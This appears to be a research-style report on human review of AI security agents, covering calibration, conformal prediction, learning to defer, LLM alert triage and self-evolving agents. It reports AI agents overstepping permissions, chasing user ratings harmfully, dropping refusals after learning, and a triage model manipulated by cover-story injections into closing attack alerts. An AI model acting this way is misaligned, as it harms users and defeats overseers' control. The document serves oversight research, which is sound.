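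A well-calibrated agent that reports 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. Language models are often badly calibrated. All three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested overestimated success rates after reviewing finished work. They predicted rates of 73%, 77% and 61%, but the true rates were 35%, 22% and 27%. These models date from before February 2026, and newer ones have replaced them.

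An agent's confidence is useful for selecting cases only if it tends to be higher for successes than for failures, which calibration alone doesn't guarantee. An agent that succeeds 35% of the time and reports 35% confidence in every task is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives the expert no reason to look at one task before another. Researchers often measure how well confidence separates successes from failures with the AUROC, the probability that a random success received higher confidence than a random failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The three models scored 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55 when they reviewed finished work.

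Some remedies, such as Platt scaling, correct the level of confidence but not the ranking of cases. Platt scaling fits a curve that converts stated confidence into observed success rates, and it keeps every case in the same order. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it cut the average gap between confidence and success from 0.42 to 0.01. Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing models to look for bugs before giving an estimate. This reduced the gap for GPT-5.2-Codex to 0.30 and seemed to improve the ranking for the other two models, though the sample was too small to be sure. It also raised the cost of each review from $0.23 to $0.52.

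Developers can train an agent to predict its own success. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with GRPO, the method that compares several attempts at one task. At each step, the agent states a confidence c between 0 and 1 that the whole attempt will succeed. Once the outcome Y is known (1 for success, 0 for failure), the agent earns

1 − (c − Y)²

The agent does best on average by stating the true probability. If an attempt has a 70% chance of success, stating 0.7 earns an average of 0.79, while stating certainty earns 0.70.

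In a text-based household game, this training reduced a small model's average calibration gap from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering its success rate. The model's ability to rank attempts from their first few steps improved much less, with AUROC rising by 0.05 to 0.10. The agent had mostly learned to predict which tasks it would fail, and was worse at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task. On the booking site, such an agent might correctly predict that it will do badly on the mobile app but fail to detect that a routine test of the search page is going wrong.

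Confidence can also seem more informative than it is. In Hathidara's offline experiments, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output ranked steps better than the trained confidence did in two of three environments. Lin, Lan and colleagues similarly found, with four models and up to 50 steps, that stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. The testing firm should compare confidence with these simple baselines on its own logs before using it to choose what the expert sees.

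### Conformal prediction and the effect of drift

Earlier agents often deferred at a threshold that their designers had chosen by judgement. *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (2026) argues that a reliable guarantee needs explicit calibration on known cases. Conformal prediction provides one even when the model's probabilities are poor. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, set out the usual procedure:

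1. Collect n cases for which someone has already established the correct verdict.
2. Give each case a score that is high when the correct verdict surprised the model. A simple score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that verdict.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α and sort the scores. The cutoff is the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new case, keep every verdict whose score is at or below the cutoff.

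The set of remaining verdicts contains the correct one with probability at least 1 − α. An agent can act when the set holds one verdict and ask a human when it holds more. Lin, Lan and colleagues describe KnowNo, a robot system that uses this principle to ask for help when too many plans remain plausible.

Suppose the testing firm has 99 labelled decisions and sets α at 10%. The cutoff is the 90th smallest score, say 0.70, so a verdict stays in the set if the model gives it a probability of at least 30%. For the harmless scan, "safe" has 55% and "unsafe" has 45%, so both stay and the agent asks a human. For the write to the payment database, only "safe" stays and the agent goes ahead. Conformal prediction selects the same case as entropy because its guarantee limits how often mistakes happen, regardless of how serious they are. With 200 decisions a day, it also allows up to 20 misses a day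 on average.

Choosing a much smaller α for dangerous actions would help, but to match the 0.08% limit for the write, the firm would need at least 1,249 labelled cases of that kind. With fewer, the procedure has no finite cutoff and keeps both verdicts every time, which means the agent should always ask before it writes to the payment database. The firm could have set that rule without any statistics.

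The guarantee also holds only on average. As Zhou and colleagues explain, a model that has memorised 90% of a population can reach 90% coverage while failing on the other 10%. The guarantee also covers each decision separately, not a whole sequence. Without further assumptions, a miss rate of α per step means the chance of at least one miss in T steps can be as high as T × α. At 1% per step, that chance could reach 100% over 100 steps.

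Drift undermines the guarantee because conformal prediction assumes that the labelled cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. If the booking company releases new code on day four, the decisions from days one to three no longer represent the cases that follow. The sets may then contain the correct verdict less often than guaranteed, and the procedure has no check that would detect this.

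Researchers have proposed several repairs:

- Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give some cases, such as recent ones, more weight. This reduces the loss of coverage under drift.
- *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) reweights cases to restore the guarantee when only the mix of inputs has changed and the firm knows, or can estimate accurately, how much more common each kind has become.
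- Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep adjusting a single parameter as outcomes arrive. Their method reaches the intended coverage over long periods however the data change.
- Zhou and colleagues train a small "audit" model on fresh labels to predict where the old model will fail, and use other fresh labels to set the cutoff.

Every method except reweighting for changed inputs relies on fresh verdicts, which are scarce on the booking site. The long-run guarantee is also of little use there, because a method can be right on average over thousands of decisions and still fail badly on the afternoon after a release.

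### Checking some decisions at random

An agent that selects cases by expected loss will not send the expert a decision if it is confident but wrong, or if it has put the action in the wrong class. The expert can look for such errors by reviewing a random sample of the decisions it did not send.

Suppose she reserves four of her 20 daily slots for this. The agent sends her the 16 decisions with the highest expected loss, and she draws four at random from the other 184. Over ten days she makes 40 random checks. If 5% of the decisions outside the top 16 are wrong, she can expect to find two errors (40 × 0.05), assuming she recognises each one. About 90 more would remain among the 1,800 decisions nobody reviews. The chance that she finds none in her 40 checks is 13% (0.95⁴⁰).

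Random checks are therefore a poor way to catch individual errors and are mainly useful for estimating the error rate. Forty checks give only a rough estimate. Two errors in 40 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 17% (a 95% confidence interval), and no errors in 40 would still allow a rate as high as about 7%. The expert can make these checks after the agent has acted, so they needn't delay the test.

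The four slots also cost money, because the agent must now handle the decisions ranked 17th to 20th without her. If each of those decisions has an expected loss of about £140, the firm gives up as much as £560 of protection a day. That may be too much in a short test with a familiar agent, but it seems reasonable for a new agent whose estimates nobody has checked.

Without random checks, the expert's verdicts would not be representative of the agent's work. Suppose she finds 48 errors among the 160 decisions that the agent selected and 2 among the 40 random ones. Extrapolating from the combined 50 errors in 200 reviews, or 25%, would give 500 errors in the whole test, which is too high because the selected cases were unusually risky. This sampling bias affects learning as well as measurement. An agent that trains on all 200 verdicts as if they were typical may conclude that a quarter of its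 ordinary decisions are wrong and become far too cautious.

The correction is to weight each verdict by the number of decisions it represents. A selected decision was certain to be reviewed, so it counts once. A randomly checked decision had a 4 in 184 chance of review, or 1 in 46, so it counts 46 times. With 48 errors among the selected decisions and 2 among the random checks, the estimate is 48 + 2 × 46 = 140 errors, or 7% of the 2,000 decisions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea in a proof. If an agent asks with probability k/T at each of T steps and multiplies every loss it observes by T/k, the two factors cancel and the estimate is correct on average. The estimate can still be far off in a particular test, since one more error among the random checks would raise it from 140 to 186.

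Conformal prediction also needs random checks, because cases that the agent selected for being risky aren't exchangeable with the rest. Only the randomly selected cases can be used to set a cutoff for ordinary decisions. With forty of them, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 2.4%.

Another remedy, proposed by Lin, Lan and colleagues, is to switch off the selection while evaluating the agent's estimates. The firm couldn't safely do that on the live site, but it could on a copy. A copy would also show what happens when the agent takes an action the expert refused. On the live site, a refusal prevents any harm, but nobody can then be sure the action would have caused any.

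### Asking for help when mistakes are irreversible

Most learning theory assumes that an agent can make up for its mistakes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can't. At each of T steps it receives an input x and either chooses an action y or asks a mentor, who shows what she would do. Let μₜ be the probability that the action avoids catastrophe at step t, if none has happened before. The chance of getting through the whole run is the product

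μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Small risks accumulate quickly over many decisions. If each of the 1,800 unreviewed decisions on the booking site carried a 0.1% risk of irreparable harm, the chance of avoiding any such harm would be about 17%.

The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's own. A good agent's total regret should approach zero as the number of steps T grows, and so should the share of steps at which it asks the mentor for help. The agent never observes μ, the chance of avoiding catastrophe, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

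Plaut, Zhu and Russell first prove that if the share of steps on which an agent asks its mentor falls to zero, there are situations in which its regret approaches 1, the worst possible value. The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections, where knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent in the others. If there are many more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but over enough steps catastrophe becomes almost certain, even though the mentor would have avoided it.

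The positive theorem adds conditions. The mentor must follow a fixed rule from a class that the agent knows, and the class must be simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes. For some classes, the inputs must also be reasonably spread out. Finally, advice must carry over between similar cases, which Plaut, Zhu and Russell call local generalisation:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

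Here m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, and L is a constant. If the mentor has approved an action for one input, taking it for a similar input can be only slightly more dangerous than taking the action she would advise there.

Under these conditions, the following procedure achieves both goals:

1. Give a weight to each rule that the mentor might be following.
2. At random steps, ask the mentor and lower the weight of every rule that predicted a different answer.
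3. At other steps, draw a rule according to the weights and see which action it recommends.
4. If the mentor has never given that action in a sufficiently similar case, ask her. Otherwise, take it.

The random questions limit how often the agent is wrong, and the questions about unfamiliar cases limit the cost of each mistake.

The theorem guarantees little for a test of ordinary length. If n numbers describe each case, the bound on the total number of questions over T steps grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). With ten numbers the exponent is 41/42, so the main term of the bound on the share of steps with questions would take about 4 trillion steps to halve. The 2025 paper improves the exponent to 21/22, which cuts this to about 4 million steps, but the booking site provides only 2,000 doubtful decisions. The paper also extends the theory to agents whose actions affect the situations they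 meet later, as they do in a penetration test. These bounds describe the worst case and leave out constants, so a real agent might need far fewer questions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it must measure perfectly how unfamiliar a case is.

A live test only partly meets some of the other conditions. Two requests to cancel a reservation may differ by one digit, yet one affects a test account and the other a real customer. Local generalisation therefore fails unless the agent's description of the case includes who owns the reservation. The expert doesn't follow a fixed rule either, since her answers change as she tires or learns more about the site, and nobody has listed the rules she might be using. New code can also make a previously safe action dangerous. In the theory, the agent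 can ask whenever it needs to. It will need to ask most often at the start, when every case is unfamiliar, and on the first day it might need 150 answers when the expert can give only 20.

The firm can still use the familiarity test without the guarantee. In the algorithm, only the mentor's answers make a case familiar, so an action the agent had taken 50 times on the booking site without review would still count as unfamiliar. The agent would have to ask about it or leave it alone. If the expert had no time on the first day, the agent would test less of the site until she did.

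## How well has selecting cases for human review worked in security?

Most of the evidence on choosing cases for human review comes from detecting malware and judging security alerts, not from penetration testing. In those fields, asking an expert about a few well-chosen cases has often caught threats that a model alone would have missed, but many of the experiments used stored correct answers instead of a human expert. Language models that close alerts without review have missed many real attacks.

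### Learning from analysts

AI², which Veeramachaneni and colleagues described in 2016, is an early example of the basic loop. It searched logs for unusual events and showed the most unusual ones to analysts, who labelled each one as an attack or as harmless. A second model learned from those labels and helped choose the next batch for review.

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (2025) describes a later system that learns from the decisions analysts already make, so it doesn't have to ask them for extra labels. In a working security operations centre, the team that handles an organisation's alerts, it cut the number of alerts analysts saw by 61% over six months. Its false-negative rate, the share of real threats it treated as harmless, was 1.36%. A system that imitates analysts can also learn their mistakes, which the false-negative rate may not reflect.

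Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, review another approach, DeepCASE. It groups similar sequences of events so that analysts can label a whole group at once, which reduced their workload by about 90% in an evaluation that included real company data. However, an attack that resembles a harmless group could be labeled harmless too.

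*PACT* (2026) does not change the deployed model until the pattern of the model's scores shifts. It then selects alerts near the decision threshold and alerts with high scores for human review. *PACT* reports fewer false alarms to investigate, with no loss of recall, the share of attacks found.

Choosing cases matters because real attacks are rare. In one large operations centre that Ndichu and colleagues cite, about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. At 10,000 alerts a day, that is one alert, and an analyst who checked 200 at random would have a 2% chance of seeing it.

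### Android malware that keeps changing

In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a malware detector on one year of apps and measured how quickly it went out of date. Its F1 score, which combines the share of malware it catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, fell from 0.99 to 0.76 after six months.

To keep the detector current, the researchers had it select a fixed number of new apps for labelling each month, then retrained it and tested it on the next month's apps. The main dataset had about 320,000 apps from 2012 to 2018, and a second had about 100,000 from 2019 to 2021. About 10% of the apps were malware.

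The model places similar apps close together. The procedure measures the model's uncertainty about a new app by calculating how badly the model's verdict fits the known labels of nearby apps. An app with both malware and harmless apps as neighbours gets a high score, so a person should review it.

The table shows the share of malware that each method missed. The baseline is a simple linear classifier with uncertainty sampling, usually the best of the earlier methods.

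| Labels a month | Older apps, earlier method | Older apps, new method | Newer apps, earlier method | Newer apps, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 48.8% | 27.7% |
| 100 | 15.4% | 13.7% | 43.1% | 27.4% |
| 200 | 14.1% | 9.4% | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| 400 | 12.9% | 7.8% | 34.7% | 21.5% |

Without updates, a detector missed 38% of the malware among the older apps. Labeling 50 apps a month, about 1% of new apps, removed more than half of those misses, even with the earlier method. But more labels didn't always help. On the newer apps, the new method missed as much malware with 200 labels a month as with 50.

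Chen and colleagues also report that their method reached an F1 score of 89% with 50 labels a month, an eighth of the 400 that earlier methods needed. But with 50 labels, the best earlier method scored 87.7%, only 1.5 points lower.

The improvement may not be due to better selection alone, because the new method also used a different model and continued training it each month, while the earlier methods started from scratch. In a case study, the new method did choose apps from the malware family that was causing the most misses, and the comparison method did not. *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (2024) uses the method as a case study of another possible problem. If the training data contain near-copies of the test apps, the scores will be misleadingly high.

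Chen and colleagues labelled these apps using later verdicts from VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus products, instead of having analysts label them for the experiment. For the newer dataset, they counted an app as malware if more than 15 products had flagged it and as harmless if none had. This left out the apps on which a few products disagreed with the rest, which a real analyst would probably find hardest.

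Removing human review altogether worked badly for DroidEvolver, an earlier detector that trained on its own predictions. Chen and colleagues cite later work showing that its own errors quickly corrupted its training.

### A system that learns when to ask

*Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) presents L2DHF, short for "learning to defer with human feedback", a system that uses an analyst's answers to adjust when it asks for review. It combines four classifiers with a reinforcement learning agent. The classifiers give each alert one of five priorities, from critical to normal, and the agent either accepts that priority or asks the analyst to check it. The system stores each answer and reuses it if the same alert returns.

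The agent earns 9 for referring a critical alert that the classifiers had ranked wrongly, and less for lower categories, down to 1 for a normal alert. It loses 5 if the priority was already correct, and gets 0 if it doesn't ask. Let p be the chance that the priority is wrong and R the reward for catching the mistake. Considering only the immediate reward, asking pays when

Rp − 5(1 − p) > 0, or p > 5/(R + 5)

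The threshold is 36% for an alert that is actually critical and 83% for a normal one, so the agent should ask sooner when more is at stake. However, it gets zero both for accepting a correct priority and for accepting the wrong priority for a critical alert. It receives no direct feedback on mistakes it didn't ask about.

Jalalvand and colleagues tested the system on two public collections of network traffic, UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2017. Each simulation ran for 12 weeks with an average of 400 alerts an hour. The single simulated analyst had 48 minutes an hour for reviews, took 1 to 4.5 minutes per alert and was always right.

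On UNSW-NB15, L2DHF correctly prioritized 97.7% of the critical alerts it processed, compared with 84.1% for the classifiers alone and 86.4% for a fixed rule that sent alerts for human review when fewer than three classifiers agreed. On CICIDS2017, the figures were 100%, 62.4% and 60%. The published gains of 13–16% and 60–67% are relative improvements based on these results.

The perfect score on CICIDS2017 excludes alerts that L2DHF never processed because the analyst ran out of time. L2DHF processed 348 of 553 critical alerts, and the other 205 kept the priorities the classifiers gave them. If those priorities were right 62.4% of the time, accuracy over all 553 was about 86%, still much better than either alternative. But L2DHF had 992 false alarms, compared with 48 under the fixed rule, because it used the analyst's time mostly on severe alerts.

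The reported 37% fall in questions is a change in L2DHF's own rate on UNSW-NB15, from 16 an hour in the first 500 hours to 10 in the last 500. The fixed rule produced fewer questions than L2DHF on that dataset, although the paper's introduction presents the fall as a comparison with other methods. On CICIDS2017, L2DHF produced about 13 questions an hour throughout and the fixed rule about 16.

In their survey, Ndichu and colleagues put L2DHF in the lowest class of evidence because its feedback was simulated. They also call its "AP accuracy" metric nonstandard and its baselines undisclosed. The original paper, by Jalalvand and colleagues, partly answers this criticism by giving a formula for the metric and describing three baselines. Ndichu and colleagues also read "AP" as "average precision", but it stands for "alert prioritisation". The simulated analyst and the unprocessed alerts are better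 reasons to doubt the results.

### When a language model closes the case

A language model can also filter out alerts before a person sees them. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested this in a simulated company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. Detection software combined signals from 35 log sources into alerts, and a language model closed those it judged harmless. In one test, the detection software found 39 of 73 attacks. Recall in the table is the share of all 73 attacks that still reached an analyst.

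| Model that closed alerts | False alarms a day | Attack alerts closed | Detected attacks lost | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | – | – | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 | 0.37 |
| Flash-lite, with limits on what it could close | 7.3 | 17 of 59 | 11 of 39 | 0.38 |

One attack can cause several alerts, so closing an alert doesn't always lose the attack. The filter would have looked successful to the analysts, because the share of alerts in their queue that concerned a real attack rose from 57% to 88%. They would have had no sign of the 12 to 17 attacks that were lost.

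Attackers could make this worse. Commands such as "ignore previous instructions" rarely worked, but a plausible cover story, such as a debugger authorised for an urgent repair, often did. With eight attempts, a simulated attacker got flash-lite to close 56% of the cases it had previously kept open.

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) found similar failures when agents could search for more evidence. They gave five kinds of language-model agent 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from attacks. Every agent missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The agents often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong. Self-review also made results worse, with one agent correcting 16 of its mistakes but turning 79 correct decisions into errors.

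Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, in which one agent challenges another's conclusion and a third requires stronger evidence before closing an alert. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people. However, the test may have been easier than it looks, because two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. With hindsight, sending every alert from those two rules to people would have missed only 2.2% of the attack alerts.

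### What reinforcement tuning changed

Canale also tried to improve a small triage model with GRPO, the method that compares several attempts at the same task. For a harmless alert, the model earned 1 for closing it and 0 for sending it to a person. For an attack, it lost 1 for closing the alert and earned 0.5 for sending it on. There were smaller rewards for citing the right evidence. If p is the chance of an attack, closing pays better than asking when

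(1 − p) − p > 0.5p, which gives p < 0.4

An alert with a 39% chance of being an attack was therefore worth closing under this scheme. Canale suggests that the model learned this incentive, but the experiments don't prove it.

In the main comparison, the model was trained on some attack types and then tested on 83 alerts from types it hadn't seen. After one pass of ordinary training on labelled examples, it wrongly closed 36% of them. GRPO raised that share in all six runs, to between 43% and 86%. A second pass of ordinary training instead of GRPO lowered it to 13%.

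When all the attack types had appeared in training, one GRPO run reduced wrongful closures from 27% to 16%. Testing only under that condition would have made the method look safe. These results also depend on few updates, because only 18 to 39 of the 320 groups contained attempts whose rewards differed enough to teach the model anything.

Raising the penalty for closing an attack alert fivefold had mixed results. The way GRPO scales rewards may partly explain this. Suppose the model sends an attack alert to a person in three attempts and closes it in the fourth. With rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1, the closure gets an advantage of −1.73. If the last reward is −5, the advantage is still −1.73, because GRPO divides the closure's distance from the mean reward by the standard deviation, and both grow by the same factor.

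Limiting the model's authority in advance worked better. In Canale's recommended system, ordinary software sends high-risk alerts straight to analysts, and the model decides only some of the rest. Across three simulations, the software detected 127 of 209 attacks, 25 of which depended on the model's verdict. Gemini 4 kept all 25 while cutting false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day, but it lost four attacks in three new simulations. Better detection software also helped. In one simulation, the same model kept 37% of the attacks with the simpler software and 67% with the improved version.

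These results show that it is risky to assume closed alerts were closed correctly. Gemini 4 closed about 71 alerts in the first test, and at least 21 of them showed an attack. An analyst who checked five closed alerts at random would have had an 84% chance of finding at least one of those 21. But Canale's simulations contain far more attacks than a real company faces. If one closed alert in 10,000 were an attack, even 500 random checks would have only a 5% chance of finding it. An operations centre would also need to plant simulated attacks and count how many the model closes.

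### Does a perfect analyst flatter the results?

Chen et al. and Jalalvand et al. both simulated analysts who never made mistakes. Simulating analysts is practical because reinforcement learning from feedback can need thousands of answers, but assuming they are always right probably makes human review look more useful than it would be with real analysts.

If a model is right with probability a and an analyst with probability h, having the analyst replace the model's verdict on a random alert changes expected accuracy on that alert by h − a. The table applies this formula to the accuracy of L2DHF's classifiers.

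| Alerts | Classifiers alone | Change with a perfect analyst | Change if the analyst is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017, critical | 62.4% | +37.6 points | +27.6 points |
| UNSW-NB15, critical | 84.1% | +15.9 points | +5.9 points |
| UNSW-NB15, medium | 95.4% | +4.6 points | −5.4 points |

The better the model is, the more the result depends on the analyst. A good selection rule improves the result by choosing alerts on which the model is weak, but people may find the same alerts difficult. L2DHF also stores and reuses analysts' wrong answers. Jalalvand and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest second reviewers or regular audits.

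Their simulated analyst also ran day and night for 12 weeks without fatigue, unlike the testers in Anthropic's study. But a real expert can explain a mistake or notice that two alerts belong together, and a simulation that supplies only labels omits that help.

### What carries over to a live test

The findings that an agent collects on the booking site are like alerts in that they can usually wait until the evening, and the expert can correct a wrong verdict the next day. The evidence from triage is therefore most useful for these findings. It suggests that she should check some of the suspected weaknesses that the agent dismissed as well as those it reported.

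The evidence is weaker for selecting actions to review. Reviewers can take a month to label an Android app, but they may have to decide on a request to alter a booking before the agent sends it. Without review, a triage model that wrongly closes an alert fails to stop someone else's attack, whereas a testing agent that wrongly proceeds causes the damage itself.

The agent's actions also make selection rules harder to compare. Canale could send the same alerts to several models because closing one alert didn't change the next. On the booking site, each answer affects what the agent does and therefore which decisions come up later. The firm can't tell from one test's log what would have happened under another rule, so it would have to repeat the test on fresh copies of the site.

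A ten-day test also provides much less data than these studies used. Chen and colleagues' detector started with about 30,000 labelled apps. L2DHF's classifiers trained on 175,000 labelled alerts from each dataset, and on UNSW-NB15 its agent then received about 28,000 answers in 12 weeks. At 20 judgements a day, the booking company's expert would need almost four years to give that many. For such a short test, a fixed rule based on expected loss is more realistic than one the agent learns during the test.

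The firm could still test for lost attacks the way Canale did. Before the live test, it could plant dangerous situations on a copy of the site, including kinds the agent hadn't seen, and count how often the agent asked for help. If the agent asked about only 24 of 40 situations, it would have missed 40%. Before using the agent on the real site, the firm should then write stricter rules about when the agent must ask for help.

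## How can learning on the job make the agent worse?

A trial on a copy of the booking site measures the agent as it is that day. If the agent then learns for ten days on the real site, the result may no longer hold by the end. Several experiments since 2025 have found that agents become more willing to do harmful things after learning from ordinary, harmless work.

### Environment drift and agent drift

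Environment drift can make a lesson wrong even if the agent hasn't changed. For example, the agent might learn about a search filter on day two, and then new code might replace that filter on day four.

Agent drift is an unintended change in the agent's behaviour caused by its own learning. Suppose the expert approves several cancellations of test reservations, and the agent stores each one as a success. By day seven its memory contains many of these successes, and it stops asking before it cancels, even though the site and the scope haven't changed.

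If the testing firm saves versions of both the agent and the site, it can distinguish drift in the agent from drift in the environment. The agent has drifted if its day-one and day-seven versions behave differently on the same copy of the site. If the day-one agent does worse on a copy of the new site than on a copy of the old one, the environment has drifted.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes how an agent can remember a strategy that worked but lose the conditions that made it appropriate. For example, an agent testing a live site might send a rapid series of searches at three in the morning, see no harm, and record only that the search page can handle rapid searches. If it acts on that lesson at noon, when customers are on the site, it could cause an outage.

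### Four ways to misevolve

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested how an agent's safety changes as it learns. They looked for harmful, unintended changes, which they call "misevolution", in the agent's model, memory, tools and workflow. Developers usually design the learning procedure to improve task performance, so it has no built-in mechanism for preserving caution.

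In the main memory experiment, a coding agent worked through three rounds of software repair tasks and condensed its experience into strategies. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them in its prompt, although the model's weights were the same throughout. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

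Agents also learned from memory to pursue good ratings at the user's expense. Shao and colleagues gave seven models 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and the ratings they had earned. In one case, a medical agent whose record favoured reassurance suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. None of the models' responses were unsafe without the records, but 71.8% were with them. The researchers wrote the records by hand, so the experiment shows how much damage a misleading record can do, but not how often an agent would acquire one.

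They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had refunded an unreasonable request, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. The exact round means little with one agent and ten test requests, but an expert who inspected this agent at round 50 would have had little warning.

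Training the weights had a more gradual effect. Two models trained for 200 steps on coding tasks they had set themselves and became steadily less safe, although the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. Another agent, which learned to operate a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

To test the tools agents write, Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool. The second was sensitive, so a careless tool could cause harm. On average, eight models behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. (The 76% in the paper's introduction is the figure for the worst model.) In about half of these cases the tool had a weakness, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. On the booking site, a script that saves pages for the final report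 would be harmless on the public site but collect personal data on a customer's account page.

The workflow experiment used a program that rearranges an agent's steps to improve its coding scores. After 20 rounds, the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests had fallen from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow made three attempts and combined them into one answer, which looked harmless. But the combining step favored detailed answers, and a detailed harmful program is usually more dangerous than a sketch.

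Simple remedies recovered only about a quarter of what the agents had lost.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After learning | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, coding agent | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory of past ratings | Unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

To address the memory problem, the researchers instructed the agent to treat past experience as reference material and decide independently. For the workflow, they added an instruction to consider safety to the combining step. Extra safety training after one model's self-training raised its rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the rate before self-training.

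A warning helped more when agents were choosing software from the internet. The best model refused 7.28% of projects with hidden malicious code without the warning and 69.0% with it. For tools that agents write themselves, Shao and colleagues propose scanning each tool before storing it and checking it again before reuse, but they didn't test this.

None of these were penetration-testing agents. Refusal is also an awkward measure for such agents, because their job includes attacks that most other agents should refuse. A better measure would be whether the agent still stays within scope and asks before it changes a booking, which none of these experiments tested.

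### Do newer models do better?

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the memory and tool experiments with 11 newer models. Several of the researchers had also worked on the earlier study, so this isn't an independent replication.

Ten of the 11 models became less safe when they had a record of past ratings. In customer service, those ten gave unsafe responses in 90% to 100% of cases, compared with 10% or less without the record. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the exception, gave no unsafe responses in any of the four fields. Adding a warning to the prompt cut GPT-5.2's unsafe responses from 100% to 0% in sales, but they stayed at 100% in customer service. Two other models did worse in sales with the warning, although a difference of two cases in ten could be chance.

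Liu and colleagues report that agents behaved unsafely in 24% to 56% of cases when they reused their own tools, compared with zero before they started learning. However, the measure counts only unsafe reuse of a stored tool, so an agent with no stored tools could only score zero. The experiment therefore can't show whether writing a new tool each time would be safer.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They let seven models collect lessons only from harmless tasks, then gave them harmful tasks on three benchmarks, two for web agents and one for household robots. Every model carried out more harmful tasks on every benchmark after learning. On one of the web benchmarks, GPT-4o's rate of carrying out harmful tasks rose from 37% to 50%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 17% to 23%.

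A longer prompt can change a model's behaviour, so Zhao and colleagues also replaced the lessons with instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful tasks with the lessons and 38% with the replacement instructions. Lessons from completed tasks mostly explain how to proceed and rarely when to stop. Retrieving more lessons at once made the agent less safe, and its safety hadn't recovered after more than 800 steps.

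Part of this effect occurs because the agent becomes more competent. In the household tests, 18% to 39% of the changes from safe to unsafe behaviour, depending on the model, happened mainly because the lessons corrected the format of the agent's output. The agent could then finish harmful tasks it had previously failed by accident.

Keeping a record of refusals made GPT-4o safer, but the model then completed fewer harmless tasks. The testing firm should store the expert's reason with each refusal, because a refusal without a reason might discourage the agent from testing cancellations at all. If the record says "This reservation belongs to a customer, so don't cancel it", the agent can still cancel its own test reservations.

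Learning doesn't always reduce safety. Liu and colleagues also let agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework, read and post for 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Some agents rewrote their own instruction files. The researchers tested four models with one of the rewritten files on 30 web pages that contained hidden malicious instructions. All four followed the hidden instructions less often than before, by 3 to 20 percentage points. The agents had read a lot about safety on Moltbook, where it was the subject of 34 of the 100 most popular posts. An agent may therefore become more careful if its experience includes enough examples of caution, though the evidence comes from a single rewritten file.

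### Permissions that nobody gave

An agent's memory can also change what the agent treats as authorised by its owner. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, tested this without an attacker. One model wrote a memory from a history of permissions and restrictions. Another model saw only that memory and a new request, and decided whether to act. A program with the correct list of permissions then checked the decision. The tasks covered procurement, finance and responses to security incidents.

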